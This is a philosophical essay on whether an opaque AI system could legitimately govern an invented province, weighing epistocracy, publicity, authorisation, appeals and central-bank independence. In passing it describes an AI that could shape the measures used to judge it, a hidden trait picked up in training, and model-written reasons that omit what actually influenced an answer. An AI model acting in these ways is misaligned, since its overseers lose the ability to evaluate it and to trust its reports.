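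A defender of Mill could correct for known differences by choosing educated voters who match the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that nobody can correct for a trait that nobody has thought of. For example, educated people might be more sexually frustrated without anyone knowing it, and therefore govern like puritans. That example is far-fetched, but he thinks the history of privileged rulers makes it reasonable to suspect that educated people have some such unnoticed trait. Sean Ingham and David Wiens generalise the point in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that choosing voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased selection.

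The weakness of Estlund's argument is that its test may be too strict for almost any form of government to pass. One could equally suspect that a majority of voters share some unknown trait that makes them choose badly. Estlund partly concedes this. He says his argument also rules out defending equal votes by appeal to some group's special insight, and he does not try to defend equal voting in general.

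Sean Donahue, in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), considers rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, "individually or collectively". He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to such rule, which is plausible for several of them. Aristotle's objection that a group can judge better than its wisest member doesn't apply, because Donahue stipulates that the AI judges better than any group of humans. No citizen gets more votes than another, so nobody has to accept that their neighbours are wiser. An AI also has no salary or family that could bias its decisions.

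But Estlund's suspicion of unknown traits is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on the rulers being human. The province would presumably choose a system that did well in tests, and training might also have given that system a trait that makes it govern badly. If the system is opaque, nobody can look for the trait directly. A perfect explanation of the system would remove this worry, so the worry challenges premise 2.

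Defining a correct decision is also difficult. Arneson points out that a neutral test can find people who reason well and know a lot about public affairs, but that these abilities serve bad aims as easily as good ones. Nobody knows how to construct a neutral test for good moral judgement. A province choosing an AI system has the same difficulty. A test of budget decisions needs an answer key, and whoever writes the key has to decide how much a clinic matters compared with a bus route.

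### A box that makes good decisions

Of these defences, only Henrik Skaug Sætra's *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020) starts from a case as extreme as the province's. Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin, which takes goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests the box does much better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons, even in retrospect. He asks whether the society should use it.

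Sætra's argument for using AI in government has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that finding out what these are is the primary purpose of politics. The second is that it should then implement the policies that are best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including complex social and economic ones. He did not think the AI of 2020 could do this, and he says that his paper is "null and void" unless AI becomes able to. There were early examples, such as a simulated tax policy that raised productivity while reducing inequality, but he calls them limited and hypothetical.

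He considers five objections:

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need to take part in politics to be satisfied. | Most people take little part now, and they could still debate society's values. |
| People won't regard a government as legitimate if they don't participate in it. | They can participate by setting its goals. |
| Machines should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. | Taken literally, this would forbid even automatic braking in cars. |
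| Nobody can follow the system's reasoning. | Politicians can't follow their economists' reasoning either, and can judge the results. |
| Nobody is accountable for the decisions. | A human council or the system's producers could be. |

The replies mostly compare AI with existing governments, which is fair, since the choice is between real alternatives. But the comparison with economists leaves out the fact that a minister who distrusts one economist can ask another, and that voters can dismiss the minister. The objection about participation is also weaker than it needs to be, because it is a prediction about what people will regard as legitimate. Answering it shows at most that an AI government could be popular.

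Sætra's defence applies only if humans choose society's values and goals democratically, supervise the system and can take over when it fails. He notes that many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour had problems during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The condition about goals is hard to meet. Suppose the province's assembly tells its system to raise mean life satisfaction. One budget would raise everybody's by 0.2 points, while another would raise it by 0.5 for 600,000 people and lower it by 0.25 for the other 400,000. Both raise the mean from 6.8 to 7.0 (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2), so the assembly's goal does not favour either, yet the choice between them is political. The assembly could add a rule against making anyone worse off, and further rules as new conflicts arise, but each rule would leave less of the governing to the system. Sætra agrees that technical questions are also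 political. His argument is a good defence of letting AI carry out a detailed programme that people have chosen, but it is a much weaker defence of giving a system final authority over priorities, as the invented province has done.

### Why being right doesn't make someone the boss

Estlund objects to all forms of rule by the competent because skill at making decisions doesn't give someone the right to make them for others. He calls the mistake of assuming that it does the expert/boss fallacy, as Tony Rost recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). A dietician may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to control what he eats, even if she can prove that all her previous clients became healthier.

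Arneson can accept nearly all of this, because he too denies that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. He thinks that right depends on whether giving someone power would produce better results than the alternatives. A lifeguard in the beach case can therefore become the boss when a dietician can't, because the neighbour's diet is mostly his own business, whereas the people in the water will drown unless the sunbathers do as the lifeguards say.

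This reply works well for emergencies and narrow tasks, where it is clear what people owe each other, but it is less convincing for a provincial budget. People who agree that they owe something to the sick can still disagree about how much they owe and how much they may keep for their own children. The lifeguard example doesn't resolve such disagreements. So the objection fails against a right to organise help that everyone has a duty to give, but much of it still applies to a right to decide which duties come first.

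A perfect explanation of the system's reasoning would not answer this objection. It could convince every inhabitant that the system's budget was the best one, but the objection applies even if the system is right.

### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano grounds democratic authority in *public equality*. As Rost summarises the idea, institutions must treat people as equals in ways that they can recognise as equal treatment. This recognition matters because people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and their views of the common good tend to favour their own interests. Giving each person an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see, even if they dislike the result. In the province, the inhabitants of the valley whose clinic lost money may have been treated fairly, but they have no way to see that and had no say in the decision.

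One reply is that the system does treat people equally, since it gives none of them a say. Sætra makes this point, and Arneson notes that Niko Kolodny's related theory allows something similar. Kolodny thinks what matters is that nobody has more power over others than others have over them. If a random process that nobody controlled settled all political questions, everyone would equally lack influence, and nobody would be anyone's inferior.

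An AI system would not exclude everyone from power equally, because somebody chooses its goal, sells it and can switch it off. Sætra himself observes that putting AI in power also means, in a sense, putting the companies and individuals that create it in power. Equal exclusion would require a system that nobody could influence, and very few people would want to live under one.

Arneson's better reply is that equal votes may do little for equality. Protestants in mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland had a stable majority, and he imagines them using it to pass laws that subordinate Catholics in many ways while every Catholic keeps the vote. A ruler who had all the power but made everyone else live as equals might do more for equality. Chiara Destri makes a related argument that theories grounding democracy in equal relations between people can't explain why democracy should be *necessary*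 for legitimacy.

These replies show that an equal say does not guarantee equality, and that public equality has to be weighed against other kinds of equality, which could outweigh it if a democracy were bad enough. They don't show that people can do without an equal say, since the Catholics in Arneson's example would hardly have been better off if they had lost their votes as well.

If the system could fully explain its reasoning, about half of the objection would disappear. The valley's inhabitants could see that it had given their interests the same weight as everyone else's. But they would still have had no say in what that weight should be or what counted as an interest.

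### Freedom from a master

Philip Pettit's objection applies even to power that is never used. He defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices. Arneson discusses a troll under a bridge who could stop anyone from crossing, but who everyone knows is firmly disposed never to do so. On Pettit's definition, the troll still dominates the people who cross, because they cross only as long as he is willing to let them. An AI system that could cut anyone's benefits but never did so wrongly would dominate people in the same way. For Pettit, the state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over it.

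It isn't obvious that a machine can dominate people. A river can flood a village, but nobody says it dominates the villagers, because it has no will for them to depend on. If an AI system also has no will in the relevant sense, Pettit's objection applies to the officials and companies that control it, which would make the objection easier to state and no less serious.

Pettit also proposes a test of freedom, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Arneson first replies that everyone could look the troll in the eye, and that the troll might be offended if they bowed. Arneson then argues that even someone who cares only about domination should sometimes accept a benign master. Suppose that without a strong ruler, private bullies would dominate their neighbours and frequently hurt them. If only a nondemocratic government could stop the bullies,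 and it could be trusted as much as the troll, people might suffer less domination overall under it, or at least a much less harmful kind.

Arneson lists the assumptions that the reply needs: people can compare different kinds of domination, ending the private kind does more good than ending the public kind, no democracy can do the job, and no other evils outweigh the benefit. In the province, nobody has suggested that only an AI system could restrain the bullies. And the troll is harmless because everyone knows that he is, whereas an opaque system with a clean record could still behave quite differently in circumstances that haven't come up yet.

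A perfect explanation would deal with that last difficulty, but it would not satisfy Pettit, because a troll who explains his decisions still has power over people. Giving people the power to overturn the system's decisions would help more, and explanations would make that power much more useful, since people would know what to contest. A system whose decisions people could understand, challenge and reverse might come close to what Pettit wants, though it would have much less authority than the province's system.

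### What a people can achieve together

Donahue thinks that AI rule escapes the usual objections, and he uses this conclusion to argue for a new one. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives *peoples*, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

Suppose the people of one province spend ten years arguing about free clinics, winning over the doubters, raising their own taxes and building 40 clinics. In another province, an AI system decides on the same 40 clinics and builds them in two years. Patients there get the same care, or even better care because it comes eight years earlier. But only the people of the first province can look back on the clinics as something they did. Cillian McBride makes a similar point in favour of proceduralism in *Democratic ownership and deliberative participation*,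 arguing that democratic ownership involves taking part in a kind of collective agency, which theories that look only at outcomes are less able to explain.

The most obvious reply is that people were ill during those eight years. If the faster clinics saved 50 lives a year, 400 people died in the slower province who could have been saved, and few people would tell a bereaved family that its achievement had been worth it. Peoples also commit collective wrongs, and a system that prevented an atrocity would not have deprived them of anything worth having. A defender of Sætra could add that setting a society's goals is an achievement too.

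Donahue's emphasis on opportunity helps with the point about wrongdoing, because a chance to do right is also a chance to do wrong. The 400 lives are a greater difficulty. They suggest that collective achievement is one good among others, and that it can justify keeping some important decisions in human hands, but not all of them whatever the consequences. Even this limited conclusion would count against the province, because it has handed over its whole budget.

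Here too, explanations would make no difference. Inhabitants who fully understood why the system had built the clinics would still not have built them themselves. If they debated the explanation and could reject the plan, the achievement might become theirs, but the system would then be making recommendations rather than governing.

An instrumentalist can answer Christiano, Pettit and Donahue by counting public equality, freedom and collective achievement as results. Arneson shows that this is possible for equality and freedom, and the same approach should work for achievement. This reply would save instrumentalism but undermine the argument from results. Once these goods count, a rise in life satisfaction from 6.8 to 7.0 no longer shows that the province has the best available government, because the survey did not measure them. To keep its argument, the province has to claim that only welfare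 matters, which Christiano, Pettit and Donahue all deny.

### Whether people can judge the record

Raz's theory lets people accept an authority without understanding its reasoning, but they must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether it meets his test of legitimacy. Adriana Placani calls this the knowability condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and criticises his theory because of it. Under this condition, the clinic managers must be able to find out whether they do better by following the system's figures.

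Rost argues that a large gap in ability could take this power away. He thinks theories of government have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and the ruled. Legislators can judge a central bank, for instance, because they and their economists can check whether it met its inflation target. Rost asks what would happen if a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human institution, held a limited role in government and sincerely tried to carry it out.

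Rost sees two problems for Raz's test, and each makes the other worse. The AI's policies could change society so much that nobody could work out what would have happened without them. The AI would also understand the measures of its performance better than its judges did, so it could anticipate and shape those measures. Rost considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimacy for AI government, but that route gets harder as the gap in understanding between the AI and its judges grows.

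He also distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to examine it, and better tools may solve that. It is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access. In that case, no explanation could be both complete and simple enough for anyone to understand.

Rost argues that instrumentalists cannot avoid the problem by looking only at results, because someone still has to judge them. People need a good measure to judge results independently, and if the gap between people and the AI were large enough, only the AI might be able to tell whether a measure was still good.

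This last step is too quick. People who can't cook can still tell that a meal is bad, and a mother in the province doesn't need to match the system's abilities to know that her child waited five hours to see a doctor. Rost also describes an AI that surpasses humans at everything, and nothing suggests that the province's system does. But he calls a gap radical once the overseers can no longer evaluate the AI for themselves, and that point could come sooner in a narrow field such as budgeting. It could also come because, as Cyr warns, automation can make people complacent and erode their skills. A finance department that hasn't drawn up a budget for ten years will be bad at checking one.

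The mother can tell that the wait was too long, but she can't tell whether a different budget would have shortened it or what the system gave up elsewhere to keep it at five hours. If only the system can estimate these things, the inhabitants would have to rely on its estimates to decide whether it should govern them.

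## The demand that the public can find out why it is governed as it is

Premise 2 of the argument from results is that rulers owe the governed nothing further that an opaque system cannot give them. An explanation is the most obvious thing such a system can't give. If the province's inhabitants have a right to know why one valley's clinic got more money than the next valley's, they keep that right even if life satisfaction rises, just as a fund manager's clients are still entitled to see the accounts when returns are excellent.

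Whether premise 2 is true depends on what people need to know. This could be the reasons for each decision, how the system works in general, or only who put it in charge.

### Taking part and understanding

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that relying on opaque algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making. In its view, a legitimate way of making public decisions has to let people take part in it and understand it, and the more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.

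He calls this kind of government algocracy, meaning that algorithms structure and limit how people can participate in public decisions. The word can apply even when people still hold power. A tax office, for example, is partly algocratic if software picks the people to audit, even if an official signs every letter. The complaint is separate from concerns about privacy, because the office could get everyone's consent to use their data and still be unable to say why it audited a particular person.

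Danaher thinks that both results and procedures count towards legitimacy. If only results counted, he argues, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. But he admits that the line between results and procedures is blurry, and an instrumentalist can count the witnesses' suffering as a bad result.

Danaher illustrates how algorithms limit understanding with an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with room, so a novel might sit beside a toaster. The workers know that the point is to save space and time, but none of them could fill an order without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions will also become hard to understand through a series of small changes, each of which people accept because the results are better.

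Danaher rejects the view that the workers understand enough and that taxpayers likewise need to know only that the audit software looks for likely tax evaders. Because the state is using force, he argues, it treats people as moral equals only if they can examine and dispute the factors that make the system work, which they can't learn from its general purpose. He doesn't ask for every technical detail. In the province, people would learn too little from being told that "the system sets benefits so as to raise life satisfaction", but they could dispute a the statement that "it lowers payments to families who have recently moved".

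This is persuasive up to a point, since a system with a purpose everyone shares can still rely on a hidden factor that nobody would defend. But Danaher doesn't say how much detail is enough, and ordinary governments often provide very little. He accepts that people already defer to experts they can't check, and calls this a compromise that they should probably overcome if they could. That makes understanding sound like an ideal that governments can partly meet and people can weigh against other things. He weighs it this way himself when he doesn't recommend getting rid of tax algorithms, because they could recover money that public services need and careful designers might make them less biased than officials. His argument is a reason against the province's system, but not a decisive one.

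He is pessimistic about remedies too. A human reviewer can't follow a system whose reasoning nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, the public depends on the specialists. Giving everyone a personal AI to explain the government's AI may be the least far-fetched of the technical fixes he considers, now that anyone can ask a chatbot about a benefits letter. But people would then depend on whoever built the chatbot. He adds that when people and computers played chess as teams, the top human players were often poor partners because they second-guessed the machine too much.

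### From power to publicity

Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022) starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI can concentrate this power. For example, the head of the company behind the COMPAS risk score could affect court decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

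Lazar argues that good ends are normally not enough to make the use of power permissible. Those who hold power must also use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls proper authority. Together, these cover roughly what other writers mean by legitimacy. Procedural legitimacy requires that power has limits, that its holders apply public rules consistently and let people answer the evidence against them, and that somebody can enforce these requirements and replace the power holders if necessary. Proper authority comes from the authorisation of the governed, usually through democratic procedures.

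Both depend on what he calls the publicity requirement, which is that the people who authorise power must be able to determine whether its holders are using it legitimately and with authority. Voters can't hold officials to rules if they can't tell whether the officials follow them. Like Christiano, he thinks equality requires that people can tell whether the powerful treat them as equals. Authorisation resembles consent in that it counts for little when people don't know what they are agreeing to, and they can't withdraw it unless they know it is still in force.

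The public has to know how decisions are made and by whom, so the powerful must be able to explain them. Many writers think the powerful owe this duty mainly to the person whose case is being decided. Lazar thinks they owe it mainly to the whole political community, because everyone's equality and everyone's authorisation are at stake. Officials therefore needn't explain every decision, provided they could if asked. Their explanations have to satisfy a reasonably competent citizen, not each individual. Officials can often meet the requirement by explaining the decision system as a whole.

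This answers the common worry that explanations would help people cheat. If a tax office told everyone what triggers an audit, some people would avoid the triggers. Since the duty to explain is owed to the community, the office could explain its methods to elected representatives in private, as Lazar thinks an army should do when it uses AI against an enemy.

Lazar's best real example of what such an explanation can reveal is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent people notices to repay benefits. A lawsuit revealed that it averaged people's income over time, which he says it should not have done. A hypothetical person who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and drew benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. She would look like a cheat for truthfully declaring no income. Anyone can understand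 averaging once they are told about it, so Robodebt is good evidence for disclosing rules but weaker evidence that people must understand the patterns a system has learned.

For learned systems, he wants engineers to say how easily the result could have been different. Several models may score equally well in tests but treat particular families quite differently, and an engineer may choose among them arbitrarily. A family whose benefit depended on that choice would have reason to object, and the public can learn about the choice even if nobody can trace the model's reasoning.

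### The litter constables and the horoscope

Lazar uses examples to test how much the publicity requirement demands. In one, a town decides to appoint 1,000 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells a passing man to pick up litter he didn't drop. If she had real authority, her order would give him a reason to obey. But she can't show that the town appointed her, and he can't find out. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

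That seems right, but a badge would solve the problem, because the passer-by only needs to know that the town appointed the constable, not why the computer picked her over her neighbour. An opaque system can pass the same test if the assembly publishes the law that set it up. The constable example is therefore a good argument for a public record of who authorised what, but it doesn't show that anyone has to understand a system's reasoning.

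The record has to cover more than the founding law. Governments often hire contractors to build these systems, and Lazar points out that contractors have no authority to adapt the law as they go. If the contractor's engineers decided how the province's system treats people who never answer the life-satisfaction survey, they made a political choice that the assembly may not have known about.

The other example does concern reasoning. One person bases every decision on an astrologer's pronouncements, and by luck everything goes well. Another makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the second person is more self-determining. He argues that a community likewise gives up some self-determination if it relies on models that even AI scientists can't really understand.

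The astrologer example depends largely on luck, because the client has no good reason to expect sound advice, whereas the province would have test results and a two-year record. A driver who follows a satnav without knowing how it picks a route is a closer comparison. Few people would say that she has lost control of her life, but she chose the destination. If the satnav also chose where she spent her holidays, and she could say only that she had enjoyed the previous ones, she would be much more like the astrologer's client. The invented province's system makes this kind of choice when it decides how much clinics matter compared with buses.

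Lazar claims only that relying on an opaque process leaves a community less self-determining than it would otherwise be. That loss matters, but large enough benefits could outweigh it. He also says that overwhelming moral importance can override demands for legitimacy and authority more generally. Stopping a famine that nothing else could stop might be important enough, but a rise of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale seems unlikely to be.

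### What voters can authorise

If authorisation matters, perhaps voters could authorise the opaque system. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Joe Slater (2025) imagines an AI named Landru that designs policy from data about what the population wants. Its policies are better than the politicians', and the politicians start to copy them. Eventually the voters hand all policy over to Landru in a referendum.

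Slater thinks that even if every policy were good and popular, a community would lack something if it didn't make the decisions itself. An employer can feel wronged when an assistant orders new office furniture without asking, even if it is exactly what the employer would have chosen. If the employer had told the assistant in advance to decide such things, the assistant would have done nothing wrong, but the employer still wouldn't have made the decision. This matters to Slater because he thinks a community, like a person, is autonomous only if it is responsible for the shape its life takes.

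One referendum isn't enough for this. He asks whether a vote every fifty years on keeping Landru would be enough, and answers that the public needs a regular say, but doesn't say how often. Voters also need to know something about the policies and the reasons for them. He concludes that they couldn't authorise Landru's decisions if Landru were a black box, because nobody could give them this information.

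That conclusion is too strong. Voters authorise governments without knowing most of what those governments will decide, and they could knowingly accept a system whose reasons they will never learn. But they would find it harder to judge that system at the next vote. Suppose the province's system closes a village clinic. It may have done so because few patients came, or because the villagers give low scores in the survey whatever anyone does, so money spent there hardly raises the average. Many voters would accept the first reason and be appalled by the second. If they can't tell which it was, they can vote on whether they like the closure, but not on whether they accept the reason for it.

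Slater doesn't require that everyone understand the explanation, as long as some people do and can pass it on. Pamuk sees a danger in this because governments often don't understand the systems they buy, so the people explaining a system may work for the company that built it. Those people can choose what to simplify or leave out, and voters can't easily remove them.

Officials who apply the law face a more specific demand, because their authority comes from carrying out what an elected assembly has decided. The public can check that they are doing so only if each decision rests on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and only if people have access to those reasons. Decisions based on learned patterns can fail to meet both conditions. Suppose the province's system cuts a family's benefit because families with similar files have often earned more than they declared. If the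 law ties the payment to this family's income, what other families earned doesn't establish what that income is.

This demand can't apply to every step of every decision. A police officer who recognises a driver from the photo on a licence can't say how she does it, and nobody expects her to. If a camera recognises the driver instead, the public loses no explanation it used to get. The public does lose an explanation when an opaque step replaces a step that officials used to give reasons for, as in the family's case.

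### Whether accuracy is enough

In medicine, accuracy often seems to matter more than explanation. Alex John London argued this about medical AI in 2019, and Lazar discusses the objection at length. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. The province's supporters could likewise argue that good results matter more than an explanation of their system's budget.

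Lazar first replies that the objection would equally excuse a wise and kindly dictator, whom people have good reason to overthrow simply because he is a dictator. This won't persuade an instrumentalist like Arneson, who would ask whether life would be better after the coup.

His more useful reply is that medicine has safeguards that government often lacks. Researchers can test a treatment in trials. In a well-run health system, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. Many public decisions have no correct answer to test against, or they change what people are trying to measure. The agencies that use AI may not deserve blind trust, and their interests may conflict with those of the people they govern.

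A government with all these safeguards would therefore owe less explanation. Lazar more or less accepts this, since he says the medical case offers some insight into when people can tolerate opacity. The province could adopt some of these safeguards by comparing districts with and without the system and having an independent body run the survey. But no trial can settle what the province's priorities should be, and the inhabitants' interests conflict, because money spent on one valley's clinic can't be spent in another valley.

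A patient can also refuse the treatment or ask for a second opinion, but nobody in the province can opt out of the budget. So even with good trials, the comparison with medicine leaves out a reason the public might be owed more of an explanation than patients are.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

Human officials are opaque too. A benefits officer may believe that she refused a claim because the rent receipts were missing, when she would have overlooked their absence if she had liked the claimant's accent. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether demanding more of algorithms than of people is a double standard. If legitimacy requires explanations and people can't give true ones, the legitimacy of human government is also in doubt.

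Lazar rejects such a gloomy view of human reasoning, but his main reply is that, even if it is right, an institution can explain a decision without knowing how its officials actually reasoned. It can say which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave, whether they treated similar cases alike and who authorised them to decide.

This is a good answer, and it defends the AI system almost as well as it defends the officials, because the province can document its procedures, data, tests and authorisations without knowing what goes on inside the model. The main exception is the rationale. When an officer gives a reason, her manager can ask follow-up questions, check whether she applied the same reason last week and discipline her if she made it up. A language model can also write out a reason, but Anthropic found in experiments that such reasons often omit what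 influenced the answer, and disciplining a model makes little sense.

Scale is a better ground for treating AI systems and human officials differently. Suppose 200 officers handle equal shares of the province's benefit claims, and one is prejudiced against people from one housing estate. Only about 1 in 200 claimants from the estate will get that officer, and on appeal they will probably get a different one. If a single system handles all the claims and has learned the same prejudice, it affects every claimant from the estate, and running it again gives the same answer. Machine-learning systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. A change to the input that no person would notice can sometimes reverse the output, so supervisors are less reliable at spotting a system's doubtful decisions than a person's.

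In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people. The housing estate is plausibly one of them. But that example supports more testing of the system and more comparison between groups, which the province can do even if it cannot explain any single decision.

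### Duties that a machine doesn't have

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) raises a different objection to Danaher's argument. It holds that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when the opacity leads to violations of the public's rights or of the duties that rulers owe the public. It then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with somewhat less force, and critics of algocracy would need a new argument.

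Opacity plausibly does harm only by causing some other harm. If an opaque system picks the order in which lorries sweep the streets, and every street gets swept, it is hard to see who could complain. If an opaque system cuts a family's benefit, and the family can't contest the cut because nobody can say what caused it, the government has denied the family a chance it was owed. Lazar's view seems different because he says publicity is part of what legitimacy is, but most of his reasons for publicity concern equality, accountability and informed authorisation. In practice, people who hold either view would object to mostly the same systems.

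The claim about duties is less convincing, because people don't lose their duties by handing a decision to something that can't have any. The engineers who designed a bridge and the council that opened it have duties to the people who cross it, though the bridge itself has none. Likewise, the assembly that installed the province's system, the officials who run it and the company that supplies it all have duties to the inhabitants, even if the system owes them nothing. The critique would be much stronger against a system that nobody had set up and nobody could switch off.

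### Explaining the system and allowing appeals

A government might meet the publicity requirement by explaining the system as a whole and giving people a right of appeal. The US State Department did neither when it introduced its "Catch and Revoke" policy in March 2025. As Pamuk describes it, an AI tool searched foreign students' social media for support for designated terrorist groups, and 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked within a month and a half. The government didn't show students the evidence against them or tell the public how it used AI in the decisions.

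An explanation of the system would have covered what counted as support, which posts the tool read, how often it was wrong and who had the final say. An appeal would have let a student show that a post was a joke, or that someone with the same name wrote it. People need both, because publishing the definition of support lets the public object if it is too broad, but doesn't help a student whom the tool has mistaken for someone else. An appeal can help that student, but may still leave a bad definition in place for everyone else.

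Lazar could accept this combination, since he allows explanations of the whole system when the stakes and practical difficulties favour them. Danaher would insist that the explanation list the factors that matter. Pamuk would also require officials to justify the system's aims and social effects in public debate, and to face consequences if they fail. She doesn't expect everyone to accept their reasons, so her standard is easier to meet than the standard set by theories that require reasons nobody could reasonably reject.

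The appeal has to work even though nobody can follow the system's reasoning. An officer can take the family's file, apply the published rules and work out the payment herself. If her figure differs from the system's, hers should stand. If another opaque system heard the appeal, the family still couldn't find out why it received the payment it did. Appeals need not be expensive. If the province makes 60,000 benefit decisions a year, 2 per cent of families appeal and each appeal takes three hours, the work comes to 3,600 hours, enough for two or three full-time officers. Families who don't suspect a mistake won't appeal, so officers should also rework some files chosen at random.

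This kind of appeal needs a published rule for the officer to apply. The province could write one for benefits, but it has left the system to decide for itself how to divide money between clinics and buses:

| What the public needs to find out | Benefits, if the assembly sets the rules | Clinics and buses, if the system sets the priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the system its power? | Yes, from laws and contracts. | Yes, from laws and contracts. |
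| What did its developers train it to do, and on what data? | Yes, if the supplier discloses it. | Yes, if the supplier discloses it. |
| Does it treat similar cases alike? | Mostly, by testing matched files. | Only roughly, because few valleys are alike. |
| Do its decisions follow rules that the public has accepted? | Yes, by working out some payments by hand. | No, because there are no such rules. |
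| Can a person correct its mistakes? | Yes, by deciding the case afresh. | Only factual ones, such as a wrong patient count. |

An opaque system could therefore set benefits and still meet a reasonable version of the publicity requirement. Its reasoning would remain unexplained, but the public would know what the payments should be and could check them. Danaher might still object that people don't understand the system itself, but this objection has little force once they understand the standard its decisions have to meet and can enforce it.

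Premise 2 is false for the province's actual system, because the inhabitants are owed a way to discover and dispute the priorities that govern them, and they don't have one. They can't find out what those priorities are, and an appeal can't help a valley that lost its clinic when no rule specifies what the valley should have received.

The province could fix this by having the system draft several budgets, each with its expected effects on every valley, and letting the assembly choose one and defend the choice in public. The system might still do most of the work, but the assembly would make the final decision about what matters. The rise from 6.8 to 7.0 happened while the system made that decision, so the province would have to measure again to find out how much of the gain remained.

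## How courts, independent agencies and the public treat unexplained power

A central bank can raise mortgage costs across the country. Voters don't elect its governor, and few could follow the economic models behind its decisions. Democracies accept this only under certain conditions. It may be unfair to demand more from the province's AI system than from a central bank, but the comparison holds only as far as the system meets similar conditions.

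### What makes a central bank tolerable

Central banks choose how to pursue a goal that someone else has set. The British government, for example, sets the Bank of England's inflation target, now 2 per cent, and the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* describes central banks as independent in their choice of instruments, but not of goals.

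Paul Tucker, a former senior official at the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that expertise doesn't justify agencies' independence from politicians, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. He thinks the better justification is that governments find some promises hard to keep. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to cut interest rates before an election, because the new jobs arrive sooner than the higher prices. Firms and unions know this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country can end up with higher inflation without the extra jobs. Officials who never face an election, and whose reputations depend on hitting the target, can make the promise believable.

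The province can't defend its AI system just by saying that the system writes better budgets, because the province could publish those budgets as advice. The province would need to point to a promise that its politicians can't be trusted to keep. Funding clinics according to illness might be one, since assembly members could agree to it and still move the money to closely fought districts before each election. An AI system would have no seat to defend, but it would have no professional reputation to lose either. Its reliability would depend on what it learned in training, which nobody can fully inspect.

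Tucker has two other tests for whether to delegate at all. The public's views about the purpose must be broadly settled, and the agency must not make big choices about distribution or fundamental values. He says tax and social security fail the second test. The province's system fails it too, because it sets benefit levels, which are part of social security. It also divides money between clinics and bus routes, which determines which valleys gain and which lose.

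Central banks also affect distribution, as a defender of the province could point out. Higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers, and central banks have bought assets on a huge scale since the financial crisis of 2008. But this counts against the banks and does not help justify the province. The economist Larry Summers told Tucker in 2017 that monetary policy was moving closer to matters that democracies normally leave to elected bodies, so central banks' independence needed reconsidering. Tucker still defends that independence, but says that the standard defence is no longer enough and that technocracy should retreat a little.

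He sorts delegated tasks by whether they can meet his principles. Delegating a task that meets them can improve welfare legitimately, and keeping it under political control sacrifices that welfare. Delegating a task that can't meet them creates a legitimacy problem that nothing can remedy, so it is sensible to leave that task to politicians. A bigger welfare gain doesn't move a task from one group to the other. Setting benefits would still be a choice about distribution if life satisfaction in the province had risen to 7.4 instead of 7.0.

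Tucker cares about legitimacy partly because it helps a system of government survive its failures, and an instrumentalist can share that concern with long-run results. Voters who are angry with a government can vote it out and keep the system, but they can't vote out unelected officials, so those officials' failures can slowly erode trust in government itself. This weakens the province's argument, because two good years don't show what would happen after a bad one.

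Tucker also has requirements for how to delegate. An opaque system could meet some of them:

| What Tucker requires | Could an opaque system meet it? |
|---|---|
| After public debate, the legislature sets a clear goal that people can monitor. | Yes, for a narrow task such as cutting clinic waiting times. "Raise life satisfaction" leaves too many choices open. |
| The agency publishes principles for using its discretion. | Partly. Officials can publish them, but can't show that a learned system always follows them. |
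| Several people decide by vote after discussion. | No, if one system decides alone. |
| The agency doesn't restrict people's freedoms more than its goal requires. | Partly. Courts can examine the effects, and officials can test milder options. |
| The legislature learns enough to decide whether to keep, change or end the arrangement. | Yes for a narrow task, if officials publish its results and tests and can still do the work without it. |

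This list omits the power to dismiss officials because Tucker counts job security as part of independence. A central banker who could lose her job over one unpopular rate rise would soon stop raising rates when it was unpopular. Elected politicians instead keep power over the arrangement as a whole. An AI system should be legally easier to remove than a central bank governor because it has no employment contract, but removing it could be harder in practice if finance department staff no longer know how to draw up a budget.

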